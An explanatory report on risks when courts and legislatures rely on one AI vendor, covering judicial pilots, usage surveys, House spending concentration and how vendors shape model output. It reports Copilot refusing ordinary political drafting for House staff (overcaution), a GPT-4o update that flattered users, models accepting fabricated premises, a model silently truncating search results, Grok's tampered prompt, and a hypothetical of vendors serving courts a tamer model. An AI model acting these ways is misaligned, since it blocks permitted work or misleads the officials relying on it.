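# Risks of relying on one company's AI model to draft in courts and legislatures

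## What courts and legislatures draft with AI, and who supplies it

Judges, legislators and their staff now use commercial artificial intelligence to help write official documents, such as memos that prepare judges for hearings and amendments for committee members. These tools run on language models, which are programs that generate text. A handful of companies train most of the models in use, and they decide how a model responds, when a new version replaces an old one and which customers can use it. A court or legislature has a single-vendor dependence when it drafts mainly with one company's tool or model and cannot readily switch to another.

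Many risks of AI drafting have little to do with the number of suppliers. A clerk can copy an invented citation into an order whether the court buys from one company or five. Other risks exist only because a supplier is hard to replace, so the customer has to accept it when the supplier raises its price, suspends the service, or changes how the model handles a subject. Telling the two kinds of risk apart in a particular court requires knowing who drafts there, what software they use, and which companies that software depends on.

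### Who writes a ruling, and who writes a bill

Most written rulings in American trial courts decide motions, which are parties' requests for the judge to do something, such as dismiss the case, exclude evidence or enter judgment without a trial. The parties file briefs and exhibits, and someone in the judge's office reads them all and writes a bench memo, an internal document that summarises the case and analyses the issues. Federal judges usually give this job to law clerks, many of them recent graduates who stay a year or two. State trial courts often employ research attorneys, who may serve several judges. The person who writes the memo often writes the first draft of the order too. In California's civil courts, the judge may also prepare a draft decision before the hearing, called a tentative ruling, and can adopt or change it afterwards. A draft has no force until the judge signs it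 or enters it as the court's order.

Drafting a bill involves more people. A member, a committee or an outside group has an idea, and a legislative aide writes down what the law should do. In Congress and many state legislatures, nonpartisan lawyers in an office of legislative counsel turn that description into statutory language and fit it into the existing code. Committee staff prepare summaries and amendments, the committee votes, and then the full chamber votes. Legislative offices also produce many speeches, letters and questions for witnesses, and aides write much of this text too.

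The person who answers for an official text often did not write its first draft, and courts that buy AI tools rely on this point. Rob Oftring Jr., the chief spokesman of the Los Angeles County Superior Court, compared its new drafting software to the research attorneys and law clerks who have long helped judges, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026), a radio station's summary of *Los Angeles Times* reporting. The comparison describes the division of labour fairly, but it fits less well on who controls the drafter. A clerk works for one court, and the judge instructs the clerk directly and can ask about the clerk's reasoning. A vendor's software serves many courts, and the people who can change it work for the vendor or its suppliers.

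Judges use AI in different ways. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in San Diego, told the ABA Journal, the American Bar Association's magazine, that she often has AI build case timelines and summarise transcripts for settlement conferences. In technical cases, she asks it what questions a judge should put to the parties. She started with general chatbots, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and later used legal products that her court was testing. Scott Schlegel, an appeals judge in Louisiana, searches long case records with AI and sees no problem in letting it proofread a draft opinion, but he opposes using it to make decisions. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a research and support organisation for the state judiciaries, helped run interviews with 13 judges in 10 states in October and November 2025. NCSC's *Judicial use of generative AI* reports that all 13 said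 the judge must remain the decision-maker. The interviewers had picked early adopters, so the interviews indicate the range of uses but not how common they are.

### From developer to desk

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. It produces an answer to a question or document piece by piece, basing each piece on everything before it. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and use a certain tone. The company that trains the model is its developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the developers that come up most often in courts and legislatures.

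There are usually two more layers between the developer and a judge. The first is the data centre, full of specialised chips, where a large model runs. The company that owns it, the cloud host, may be a different firm from the developer. In 2024, for example, administrators at the House of Representatives tested Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which offers OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. The second layer is the product. A legal software company gets access to one or more models and adds a database of case law, its own standing instructions, citation checks and a screen designed for lawyers. The vendor is whoever sells the finished tool to the court or legislature, and it may not have trained any model itself.

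Some companies operate at several of these layers. OpenAI supplies models for other firms' products and also sells ChatGPT directly. In October 2026 Microsoft added a set of legal functions to its Copilot assistant. According to *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026), it was the fourth large AI company to launch a legal offering in five months, after Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The launch focused on contracts and law-firm work and barely addressed courts, but it changes the position of specialist vendors. Two legal AI companies, Harvey and Legora, now appear as plug-ins inside Microsoft's assistant, and any vendor that builds on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models is buying them from a company that also competes for lawyers' business.

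Traditional legal publishers also supply these tools. Thomson Reuters' *Built for the way courts work* markets the company's CoCounsel assistant to judges and clerks who move between research, citation checks and drafting bench memos or opinions. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) lists three realistic choices for an American judge today: avoid the most capable models, try them through a personal account on consumer terms, or use the AI that comes with a familiar research platform. Ho and Martin think judges are most likely to choose the third, but consider it a serious mistake to rely on those platforms alone because their AI products have lagged behind general-purpose models in the pair's tests.

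A government can also build the product itself. *AI Tool for Judges Undergoes Pilot Tests* (IANS, 2026), citing a ministerial answer to parliament, reports that India's National Informatics Centre, the government's technology agency, has developed a research assistant for judges and a second tool for dictating orders and judgments. The research assistant was in pilot testing in July 2026. Building the product within government removes the private vendor that would otherwise supply it, but doesn't establish who trained the underlying model.

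### Learned Hand: one vendor, three developers

Learned Hand, a company named after a federal judge, is the clearest example of this chain in American courts. Shlomo Klapper, who had clerked on a federal appeals court and worked for the surveillance technology company Palantir, founded it in 2024, and it sells only to courts. Its product handles certain types of motion, including summary judgment (a request to decide a case without trial), motions to compel and the approval of class-action settlements. According to *Learned Hand AI*, an entry in Legaltech Hub's directory of legal software, a user uploads the case file or syncs it from the court's own system. The software extracts the facts and disputed issues, applies the procedural standard for that type of motion, checks the citations and drafts a research memo or proposed order. The user can edit the draft there or export it to Word. KFI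 AM 640 reports that the tool can also use samples of a judge's earlier writing to help structure arguments and draft rulings.

*California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (CalMatters, 2026) reported that Learned Hand combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A court that drafts with Learned Hand therefore depends on a single vendor for the product, but depends less, if at all, on any single model developer. If Learned Hand went out of business or doubled its price, a court that had built its work around the tool would lose its motion templates, its links to the case file and the checking routine its staff had learned, even though all three developers' models remained on sale. A change of policy at OpenAI would affect only some of the models the product uses.

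How much a court is protected by a vendor's use of three models from different developers depends on engineering that the court may never see. If the vendor can send any task to any of the three models, losing one developer is an inconvenience. If one model extracts facts and another writes the draft, losing either could halt the product, or make it worse without obvious signs, until the vendor had tested a replacement. Buying from several suppliers can also hide dependence on one developer. A legislature might buy a chatbot, an office assistant and a research service from three companies whose products all send their requests to the same developer's model. A single change at that developer would then affect every draft.

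The Superior Court of Los Angeles County is the company's largest known customer. Its pilot began in February 2026 under a contract worth about $314,000, and the court expected it to run into early 2027. Six civil judges, out of nearly 600 judicial officers, have access, along with their research attorneys. David Slayton, the court's chief executive, told CalMatters that they use the tool mainly to do research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings. Judges in the pilot must review and edit any AI draft before it becomes a tentative ruling. Accounts differ on whether the tool has been used on live cases. A court spokesperson said that the testing used only motions that judges had already decided, but the contract allows tests on live cases, and the court would not say whether parties knew of any testing on theirs.

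Riverside County's superior court has a much smaller pilot. It signed a $10,000 agreement, also in February 2026, and gave access to seven attorneys who work on civil and probate matters. They mostly draft research memos for judges. Jason Galkin, the court's chief executive, said they do not use the tool for tentative rulings and described the pilot as "kicking the tires on the product".

Both pilots could expand into criminal law. The Los Angeles contract covers motions to suppress, which determine what evidence the prosecution may use, and motions for post-conviction relief, in which a convicted person seeks another hearing. It also outlines tests in the family and probate divisions. Slayton said the tool would stay in the civil division until the court's leaders were comfortable with it, and the court's spokesperson said a tool of this type was months, if not years, from being used. In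 Riverside, Klapper proposed starting with one common civil motion and expanding quickly, according to emails obtained by CalMatters. He asked for a list of the work that caused "the most pain". For criminal cases, the court pointed him to those with the biggest paper records, including death penalty habeas petitions.

One possible use that has caused particular alarm is helping with petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence as tainted by racial bias. Two judges who lead the Los Angeles court's criminal branch told colleagues at a luncheon that the tool might one day assist with these petitions. Klapper and Slayton both denied any such plan. The court later confirmed that the contract would permit it but said no such use had begun.

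Michigan's supreme court signed an earlier contract with Learned Hand, in August 2025, after a pilot in which users compared the tool's output with the court staff's own work from past cases, according to a company press release (Learned Hand, 2025). In the release, Klapper called the platform a "closed universe" that draws only on verified legal authorities and guidance from the court. That describes the material the product draws on, but the general-purpose models that turn this material into prose come from outside companies, which trained them on far more than verified law. By April 2026, Learned Hand's customers included trial courts in ten states, according to *Learned Hand's Shlomo Klapper on Why Courts Are the Next Frontier* (Ambrogi, 2026).

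Learned Hand argues that courts need AI to handle their workload. The Los Angeles court says in its joint partnership announcement with the company that it receives roughly 1.2 million cases a year, or about 2,000 for each judicial officer. Klapper expects the load to grow, partly because people without lawyers can now prepare court papers with ChatGPT. "The system is drowning and the flood hasn't even started," he said. He conceded to CalMatters that courts could perhaps hire more people, but he thinks hiring cannot keep up and that the only solution is to give every judge and staff attorney an AI clerk.

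The courts do face a rising caseload, but it is harder to say whether this tool reduces it. As of May 2026, the company said that it tested for accuracy and bias but had published no results, and Los Angeles officials would not describe in detail how they would judge whether the tool was safe to extend to criminal and family courts. Klapper's argument would also support using any other competent AI product. The risk of dependence weakens his case, because a court that handles a rising caseload with software instead of staff will have fewer people to fall back on if the software becomes unavailable.

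### How many federal judges use AI, and which products

Pilots are a poor guide to ordinary practice. The best figures on ordinary practice come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* by Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026). They compiled a list of 1,738 sitting federal judges and drew a random sample of 502, keeping the proportions of bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges the same as in the list. They emailed the sample a five-minute questionnaire in December 2025, and 112 judges (22.3%) replied.

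Of those 112 judges, 61.6% had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. Judges used products made for lawyers more than general chatbots. The AI features of Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service, had been used by 38.4%, compared with 28.6% for ChatGPT. For weekly or daily use, the figures were 13.4% and 4.5%. About a fifth of the judges had used CoCounsel, also from Thomson Reuters, and about 15% each had used Copilot and Google's Gemini. One judge had used Claude, and none had used Harvey or Legora. Thomson Reuters therefore supplied the two legal tools that these federal judges used most. The questionnaire listed tools by brand and maker, so the results don't show which developers' models the tools ran on.

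Only 1.8% of the judges, two people, said they used AI to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in cases, while 30% said they used it for legal research. The judges reported somewhat more AI use by law clerks and others in chambers, again most often for research (39.8%). Judges may not know everything their clerks do, and several wrote that they were unsure. On these figures, when AI contributed to a federal ruling, it was mostly through research done before drafting. A vendor's choices can still affect a ruling through that research, though less directly than through a tool that writes the proposed order.

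All of these numbers call for some caution. Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of error of about nine percentage points for the whole sample, but this accounts only for random sampling error, not for the 390 judges who did not answer. The true share of users in the sample could be anywhere from about 14%, if none of those judges had ever used an AI tool, to about 91%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone cannot show where the true share lies between them, because judges keen on AI may have been more likely to reply, or judges who use it may have preferred not to. Response rates were 33.7% for bankruptcy judges, 23.6% for district judges, 18.1% for magistrate judges and 11.8% for courts of appeals judges, only six of whom replied. Fifteen respondents also named a tool they used and then said they did not use AI in their work. The survey did not cover state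 courts, where most American judges sit.

### What House spending records can and cannot measure

No comparable survey exists for legislatures, but the House of Representatives publishes its offices' spending. POPVOX, a company that works on legislative data, searched those records for payments to AI companies between January 2025 and March 2026. POPVOX's *Early signs of AI tool adoption in House of Representatives spending* gives a total of $156,693. Spending in the last quarter was about three and a half times that in the first. Members' own offices accounted for roughly two-thirds of the total. OpenAI received $112,442, or 72%. Most of the remainder went to Otter.ai, which makes transcription software, to Anthropic, and to Descript, an audio and video editor.

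OpenAI's share rises to 89% among the three companies on the list that make general chatbots. This narrower comparison leaves out transcription and video tools, which do not compete with chatbots for drafting work.

| Chatbot maker | House spending, Jan 2025 to Mar 2026 | Share of the three | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $112,442 | 0.891 | 0.795 |
| Anthropic | $13,396 | 0.106 | 0.011 |
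| xAI | $300 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Total | $126,138 | 1 | 0.806 |

The last column gives the Herfindahl index, a standard measure of how concentrated a market is. One takes each seller's share of the market, squares it and adds up the squares:

$$H = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2$$

Squaring makes large shares count for much more than small ones. A monopoly scores 1, and three equal sellers would score 0.33. The House figure of about 0.81 is close to a monopoly, equivalent to a market with only 1.24 equal-sized sellers (the reciprocal of the index). The result depends on which tools the market includes. Adding back the transcription and editing tools and the other small apps lowers the index to about 0.54.

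The calculation above omits the House's Microsoft Copilot licences, which is a bigger problem than the boundary. In September 2025 House Speaker Mike Johnson announced that 6,000 House staffers would get Copilot (FedScoop, 2025). Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025) described the offer as up to 6,000 licences for one year, and said a limited number of staff in each office would get a version that can connect to their email and files. POPVOX found no spending row that names Copilot. It did find about $2.2 million in payments to Microsoft under the House's Chief Administrative Officer, but the descriptions were too generic to tie to any product. It notes that Copilot access may have been provided centrally or at no new cost.

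Even a low licence price would make Microsoft, not OpenAI, the House's largest chatbot supplier by spending. OpenAI's entire $112,442 equals $18.74 for each of the 6,000 Microsoft licences, so any higher price per licence for the year would put Microsoft first. At an illustrative price of $100, Microsoft would hold 83% of the spending and OpenAI 15%, and the index would be about 0.71. Spending would be almost as concentrated as before, but around a different company. If the licences were free, the spending figures would not reflect them at all.

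Spending is a weak measure of how much offices use AI, even where the records are complete. One payment may cover one aide for a month or a whole office for a year, and staff can use free versions. Gemini is approved for House use through Google's office software, but POPVOX could not reliably identify spending on it, only general payments to Google. POPVOX found no AI vendors in the Senate records. It attributes this to the records' format and does not treat it as proof that senators' offices don't use AI. The amounts also don't show whether staff used AI for bill summaries, speeches or replies to constituents.

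When House offices chose and paid for a chatbot themselves, they nearly always chose ChatGPT. OpenAI received 916 of the 955 payments to the three makers. This meets only half of the definition of dependence, because an office can cancel its subscription and try a rival. The House was already looking at other vendors' offers when it announced the Copilot trial, according to The Decoder's *US House starts pilot program with Microsoft's Copilot AI assistant*. Copilot may be harder to leave because it connects to the email and documents that offices already keep with Microsoft. The Committee on House Administration also required committees to write AI usage plans before they could receive licences, so a committee that switched would have to rearrange both its files and its procedures.

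## How a vendor controls what its model writes

Congressional aides who give ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot the same prompt will get different drafts. Aubrey Wilson, who trains congressional staff at the nonpartisan nonprofit POPVOX Foundation, shows them this by running the approved models live in members' offices. She told Tews (2026), in *Can Congress Use AI?*, that each responds a little differently, "almost like each model has its own personality".

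The differences come from decisions companies make at several points, from a model's first training to its latest update. The table lists these points roughly in the order they occur.

| Point of control | Who usually decides | What a court or legislature can see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Training data: the text a model learns from | Developer | Very little, except by choosing another model |
| Post-training: the later stage that shapes tone, refusals and judgments | Developer | Only the results, by testing |
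| Behaviour policy: a written statement of how the model should act | Developer | Can read it if the developer publishes it, and override the parts left open |
| System prompt: standing instructions the model gets before the user types | Developer in its own app, vendor in a product built on the model | Sometimes visible, and editable only if the vendor allows it |
| Content filter: software that blocks certain requests or answers | Developer, cloud host or vendor, sometimes with the customer's administrators | Can see refusals; control over settings varies |
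| Search: the documents the tool can consult | Vendor, plus the customer for its own files | Can see the sources cited, but rarely what the search missed |
| Routing: which model handles which task | Vendor | Often invisible |
| Version updates | Developer, then vendor | Sometimes gets notice, or can keep an old version for a while |

If a court switches to a vendor that uses the same underlying model, the decisions in the first three rows still apply, and only the others change.

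### Training and written policies

Developers disclose little about the text they train on or the people whose work shapes a model in post-training. The choice of workers can affect a model's wording. ChatGPT overused the word "delve," Ho and Martin write, because much of OpenAI's post-training data came from workers in Nigeria and Kenya, who use it more often. That word does no harm in a court order, but the same process could matter when a judge asks a model what the words of a statute ordinarily mean. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, has argued that models might help with that question. The answer could reflect the usage of the workers the developer hired, and the judge could not tell that from reading it. Ho and Martin recommend comparing answers across prompts, versions and families of models, but a court with access to only one model can compare only across prompts.

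Post-training also affects how readily a model contradicts its user, though language models in general do so too rarely. Ho and Martin had a model answer questions from the oral argument in *TikTok v. Garland*. When they put a fabricated holding into one question, the model accepted it and reasoned from it. Similarly, if a clerk mentions in a prompt that the judge is inclined to grant a motion, the model's memo may give reasons for granting it and say little about the reasons against.

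OpenAI and Anthropic both publish the policies they train their models to follow, which OpenAI calls the Model Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* ranks the company's own rules first, then instructions from businesses that build products on the model, then instructions from users. Most of the rules are defaults that those businesses and users can override. A legislative aide can therefore ask for a one-sided speech, but neither the aide nor the business that built the product can override the rules OpenAI reserves for itself.

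OpenAI and Anthropic make similar promises about politics. OpenAI says its models should help users reach their own decisions and not steer them with an agenda. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be even-handed on contested political questions by default and not to volunteer opinions on them. Both companies also address favouritism towards themselves. In a 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI ruled out its own revenue as a goal for the model. Anthropic's constitution lets Claude consider how its conduct could harm Anthropic, but otherwise gives the company's interests no special weight in Claude's advice.

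A developer can rewrite its policy on model behavior whenever it likes. OpenAI has changed its Model Spec substantially since the first version in 2024, according to the company's *Our approach to the Model Spec*. It also removed a reference to "politically unbiased" models from a separate policy paper. A spokesperson called this streamlining and said the Model Spec still stressed objectivity, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model*.

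Outside tests suggest that models follow their political rules inconsistently. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (NPR, 2026) reported a test of five chatbots with three invented New York voters (a liberal, a conservative and an independent). All five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates. When NPR added that the user was in a hurry, all except Gemini gave the liberal and the conservative lists of candidates within two or three prompts, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). OpenAI objected that the test was designed to elicit a particular response, and Anthropic said that Claude's lists merely answered the criteria in the prompts. Both objections are reasonable, but it is not unusual for an aide to be in a hurry.

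In a larger study, Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions on news topics. Their answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time", according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). That figure combines three kinds of failure, so it doesn't show how many answers were biased. Neither test involved drafting a bench memo or an amendment, and neither checked whether a model favours the company that made it.

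Legislatures are also unusual customers because nearly all of the conversations in a legislator's office would touch on politics, public policy or social issues. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 250,000 conversations, only about 5.75% of American conversations on Claude's consumer app did. A cautious default on these subjects that most customers never notice can get in the way of a legislative aide's ordinary work.

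### The same model by different routes

The model's developer writes the system prompt for its own app. A vendor usually connects its software to the model through an application programming interface (API) and writes its own system prompt, so the same model can behave differently in the vendor's product than in the developer's app.

Anthropic has used the system prompt to fix problems quickly. When France called a snap election in 2024, Claude could not know the new dates because its training data ended that April. Anthropic added information about this cutoff to the system prompt and put an election banner in its app. That banner would not appear in a legal product built on Claude. Anthropic's election safeguards that year also depended on how customers accessed Claude. It listed system prompt changes for its own website, audits of customers using its API, and cooperation with Amazon and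 Google for customers who used Claude through their clouds.

In 2026 Anthropic and the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good disagreed about how much it matters whether Claude is used through its API or on the web. Dewey Square Group, working for the nonprofit, had tested seven chatbots on questions about how to vote. In October, 13.9% of all the answers were wrong or out of date, as were one in three of Claude's. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the research used its API. The nonprofit said that it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them comparable, Bot Mutiny reports. If Anthropic is right, a vendor that builds a court product on Claude has to supply the missing safeguards itself. The nonprofit's finding, if correct, would mean that using the API made little difference on these questions and that Claude's errors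 had another cause.

Meta raised a similar objection to an earlier test of Llama 2. A spokesman said the model was for developers and the public would use the Meta AI app, which mostly directed people to state election authorities. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that when Proof News asked what Meta advised businesses that built on Llama 2, the spokesman pointed to a guide that did not mention elections and warned that safeguards could make the model perform worse. Those businesses include legal software vendors. A judge who tries out a model in a public chatbot may therefore learn little about a court product that runs on the same model.

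### Copilot's political filter in the House

The clearest documented case of a content filter affecting official work comes from the House of Representatives. Axios' *Congress bans staff use of Microsoft's AI Copilot* (2024) reported that the House banned its staff from using Copilot in March 2024. The House reversed that decision the following year, and offices could sign up from January 2026. About half of the 6,000 licences are now in use, and House officials have extended the deal, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*.

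The House's Copilot refuses political requests. A staffer showed the Post a reply in which it refused to "create content that criticizes or condemns political parties, politicians, or political groups", including tweets attacking Democrats or Republicans. But legislators' aides routinely write criticism, such as floor speeches against the other party's budget, press releases about a cabinet secretary's record, and dissenting views for committee reports. A ban on criticism applies equally to both parties, but it may hinder the party out of power more, because its offices have more to oppose.

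POPVOX Foundation has given a milder account than the Post, which describes a firm rule. In a reader comment on Decker's *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, the foundation said it was hearing from congressional staff about Copilot filters that "occasionally block outputs flagged as 'political'". An erratic filter would be harder for staff to work around than a firm rule, because they could not predict which drafts it would block.

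It is not publicly known who chose the filter. The Post calls it a guardrail "built into the system", which suggests it came with Microsoft's product. Microsoft has also adjusted Copilot's political safeguards before. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* reports that the group's research led to substantially more reliable safeguards against election misinformation in German. But the House had its own reason to want a filter, since its rules forbid staff from using official resources for campaigning.

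Who chose the filter matters for judging how much power Microsoft has here. If House administrators asked for it, the software enforces the chamber's own policy, and members can press those administrators to change it. If Microsoft imposed it on all customers of this kind, a private company has limited what elected officials can write with a publicly funded tool. Britain's Parliament has a comparable arrangement for web browsing. Its digital service does not control how its filtering supplier categorizes websites, according to a written answer published by Parallel Parliament (2026).

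For now the filter does limited damage, because the House has also approved ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and an aide who gets a refusal can use one of those instead. But the aide then has to move the work out of the system that House officials considered more secure, and loses Copilot's connection to the office's files. In a chamber that had approved only Copilot, the aide would have to write the speech without AI. An office could manage that for one speech, but it would be harder if the office had cut its writing staff because of Copilot.

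Users can easily notice a refusal, but they would find it much harder to detect a filter or system prompt that softened criticism without refusing. Neither the Post nor POPVOX Foundation reports that Copilot softens criticism this way.

Microsoft also delivers the House's own Copilot training for staff, which began in February 2026, according to *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology* (Wilson, 2026). Wilson asked Congress to fund an independent office to train staff, and warned that Congress cannot oversee AI "from a position of institutional dependency".

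### What the tool can search, and which model answers

A draft also depends on the documents that the software gives the model. The House version of Copilot that connects to staff email and files could draft a letter about a bill using what the member wrote about it last year. The Senate's Copilot Chat cannot search internal drives, shared folders or email, and receives only what a user puts into the prompt, according to the memo in 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot*. A Senate aide would have to find that earlier writing and paste it in.

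As a customer, the Senate sets some of the limits itself. It has not approved Claude, and its offices may use chatbots but not the more advanced AI tools at the centre of the debate over regulation, McDaniel (2026) reported for NPR in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*.

Minor search settings can matter just as much and are harder to see. Ho and Martin asked Claude Fable 5 to examine how a federal agency had handled objections when it withdrew its environmental review rules. The public had submitted 88,800 comments. In 18 minutes the model found the docket, read more than 500,000 words and wrote a structured memo with citations. Ho and Martin then checked the record of its steps and saw that it had taken only the top ten results of each search, apparently to save money. An objection that only one group had raised could have dropped out, and a judge who saw only the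 polished memo would not have known. If a court's vendor doesn't show that record, the court loses its best means of finding such a gap.

The type of request can also change the quality of the sources. In the voting study, chatbots generally turned to less trustworthy websites when asked for opponents' criticisms of a candidate. An aide preparing a member for a hostile debate makes a similar request. Developers also influence whether a model searches at all. In Anthropic's *Election safeguards update*, two Claude models searched the web for 92% and 95% of more than 600 prompts about the midterms. For the rest, they relied on what they had learned in training, which might be months out of date.

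Products that use several models need a rule for choosing among them. The vendor might send short motions to a cheap model and long ones to a better one, or move all of its drafting to whichever developer recently cut its price. Two parties with similar motions could then get drafts from different models on the same day. A court that had tested the tool on summary judgment might know nothing about the model that handles its discovery disputes. Learned Hand uses models from three developers, so its customers could face these problems, though nothing public suggests that its routing has caused any.

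### Updates without notice

On February 13, 2026, OpenAI retired its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT. In a piece that beSpacific reproduced as *Shifting Sands, A Cautionary Tale*, Louisiana appeals judge Scott Schlegel used the retirement to warn courts that they do not control the models their tools are built on. He wrote that an input that produced a cautious answer last month can produce a materially different one next month, even if nobody at the court has changed anything, and the public will still hold the court responsible.

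A small update can change a model's behavior considerably. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed poor ideas, and withdrew it within days. In May, the company attributed the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Some of its expert testers had felt that something was off, but other tests looked good and OpenAI released it. The company had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. A chambers that used ChatGPT that week would have had a more agreeable assistant without knowing why.

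Legislatures review software far more slowly than developers change it. According to POPVOX Foundation's *Keeping Pace*, Anthropic announced three products, including two models, between April 7 and April 17, 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the next week. Wilson testified that House approval of a new tool often takes more than a year. She proposed a faster track for low-risk requests, including minor updates to products the House has already approved. A faster track makes sense for cybersecurity, but an update that is minor for security can still change how a model summarises a bill. The developer may also consider such an update minor, as OpenAI did with its flattering update.

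Anyone who uses a commercial model faces such changes. An office that depends on one vendor will find them harder to spot than one that regularly runs the same test questions through a second model and compares the answers. Developers often let API customers stay on a dated version for a time, so a vendor can test the replacement before switching. The vendor then decides whether to tell the court about the switch.

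### Deliberate slant, accidents and product policy

Ho and Martin worry that a vendor could deliberately treat judges differently. They cite Uber, which identified regulators and police who were using its app and showed them a simulated version full of "phantom cars" that never arrived. An AI company could likewise recognise accounts that belong to a court and give them a tamer model. A judge hearing a lawsuit about a chatbot's dangers might then try the chatbot and never see the behaviour at issue. A vendor that can recognise court accounts could also change how its drafts handle a particular subject for judges alone.

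Uber's conduct shows that a company under investigation may have a motive to do this, but Ho and Martin do not report any AI vendor doing it to a court. A separate government version is dangerous when the vendor conceals how it differs from other versions. Such versions are common and usually disclosed. The Senate's Copilot, for example, runs in Microsoft's government cloud.

The best-documented example of deliberate political slant comes from Grok, a public chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation to dictate a response on a political topic, in breach of its policies, and it began publishing Grok's prompts. Two months later Grok spent "the better part of a day praising Hitler", as The Present Age's *Trusting Chatbots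 with Our Ballots (At the Worst Possible Moment)* put it. xAI blamed that episode on an update whose instructions led Grok to echo users' extremist posts, which would make it an accident. People noticed both problems quickly because the output was so bizarre. A prompt that made a model slightly more sympathetic to landlords in eviction cases could go unnoticed for much longer.

There is more evidence of unintended slant than of deliberate slant. OpenAI unintentionally made GPT-4o sycophantic. Decker found that AI-written speeches in Congress were more socially progressive than other speeches from the same party, and attributed this to the companies' writing style.

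Ordinary product policy is the most common form of control, and it needs no political motive. Westminster Brief reported that in November 2025 a British MP complained in the House of Commons that Copilot kept offering to write emails to her constituents, which she did not want, and would not help her manage her inbox despite repeated requests. Copilot's refusal to criticise politicians in the US House is probably product policy too, whoever chose it. A company can have sound commercial reasons to keep its product out of party politics, and The New Republic argues that government pressure has added another reason. Such a policy still has a daily effect on what legislators can write. A deliberate slant in a court's or legislature's drafting tool is possible, but nobody has documented one.

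## How a draft influences the official who signs it

A draft can influence the judge or legislator who receives it, even though they can rewrite any sentence before they sign or vote. Courts that buy AI tools stress that a human makes the final decision, and a slanted or careless draft does little harm if that person corrects it. But readers tend to stay close to a proposed answer, which psychologists call anchoring. They may also defer to a system that seems expert. And they often judge a case from the facts, precedents and arguments in front of them, so they may never consider what the draft leaves out.

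A law clerk's draft influences a judge in the same ways as an AI model's draft does. An AI vendor gains its own influence when its choices determine what answer the draft proposes, how sure the draft sounds or what it leaves out.

### Anchoring on a proposed answer

Random numbers can influence even experienced lawyers. In a 2006 study by Englich and colleagues, which *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) summarises, legal professionals moved their sentences towards numbers that had nothing to do with the case. In one experiment, the participants got the number by tossing two dice. Thomson Reuters' *Invisible judgments* describes a study of 167 federal magistrate judges in which researchers from Cornell and Vanderbilt found that anchoring and framing affected the judges' decisions.

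A draft ruling deserves more weight than a dice roll, because it contains reasons. The worry is that judges give it too much. Psychologists can measure the pull by giving two groups different anchors and comparing their answers. Suppose one group of judges gets a memo that proposes a nine-month sentence, and another group gets the same case with a memo that proposes three months. If the groups' average sentences are seven and five months, the anchoring index is the gap between the answers divided by the gap between the proposals:

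$$A = \frac{7 - 5}{9 - 3} \approx 0.33$$

An index of 0 would mean the memos had no influence, and an index of 1 would mean the judges' sentences differed by as much as the memos' proposals did. The numbers in this example are invented. No published experiment appears to have given sitting judges different AI drafts of the same real case, so nobody knows how strongly an AI-written bench memo anchors a judge.

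A draft probably influences a judge more if the judge sees it before reading the briefs. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges and other legal professionals are sensitive to the order in which they see evidence and to evaluations they make along the way. A tentative ruling is one such evaluation, and a judge who receives one from software before reading the briefs starts with an evaluation the judge didn't make. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge, warns in *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking* that a judge who turns to AI before reviewing the record and hearing argument may let the tool shape the analysis, which can quietly magnify confirmation bias. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, wrote and released 130 pages of findings and conclusions in the traditional way before having an AI tool draft its own version, according to Bloomberg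 Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*. The AI draft could not have influenced his ruling, but working in that order saves no time.

People who decide before seeing an AI's answer can still be swayed by it if they are allowed to change their own. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants looked at 12 faces and said whether the group was more sad or more happy. They then saw a biased AI algorithm's answer for the same faces and could change theirs. They did so on about 33% of trials when the algorithm's answer differed from theirs, compared with 0.3% when it matched. That task takes only a moment, and a judge who has spent a week on a case will presumably be harder to sway.

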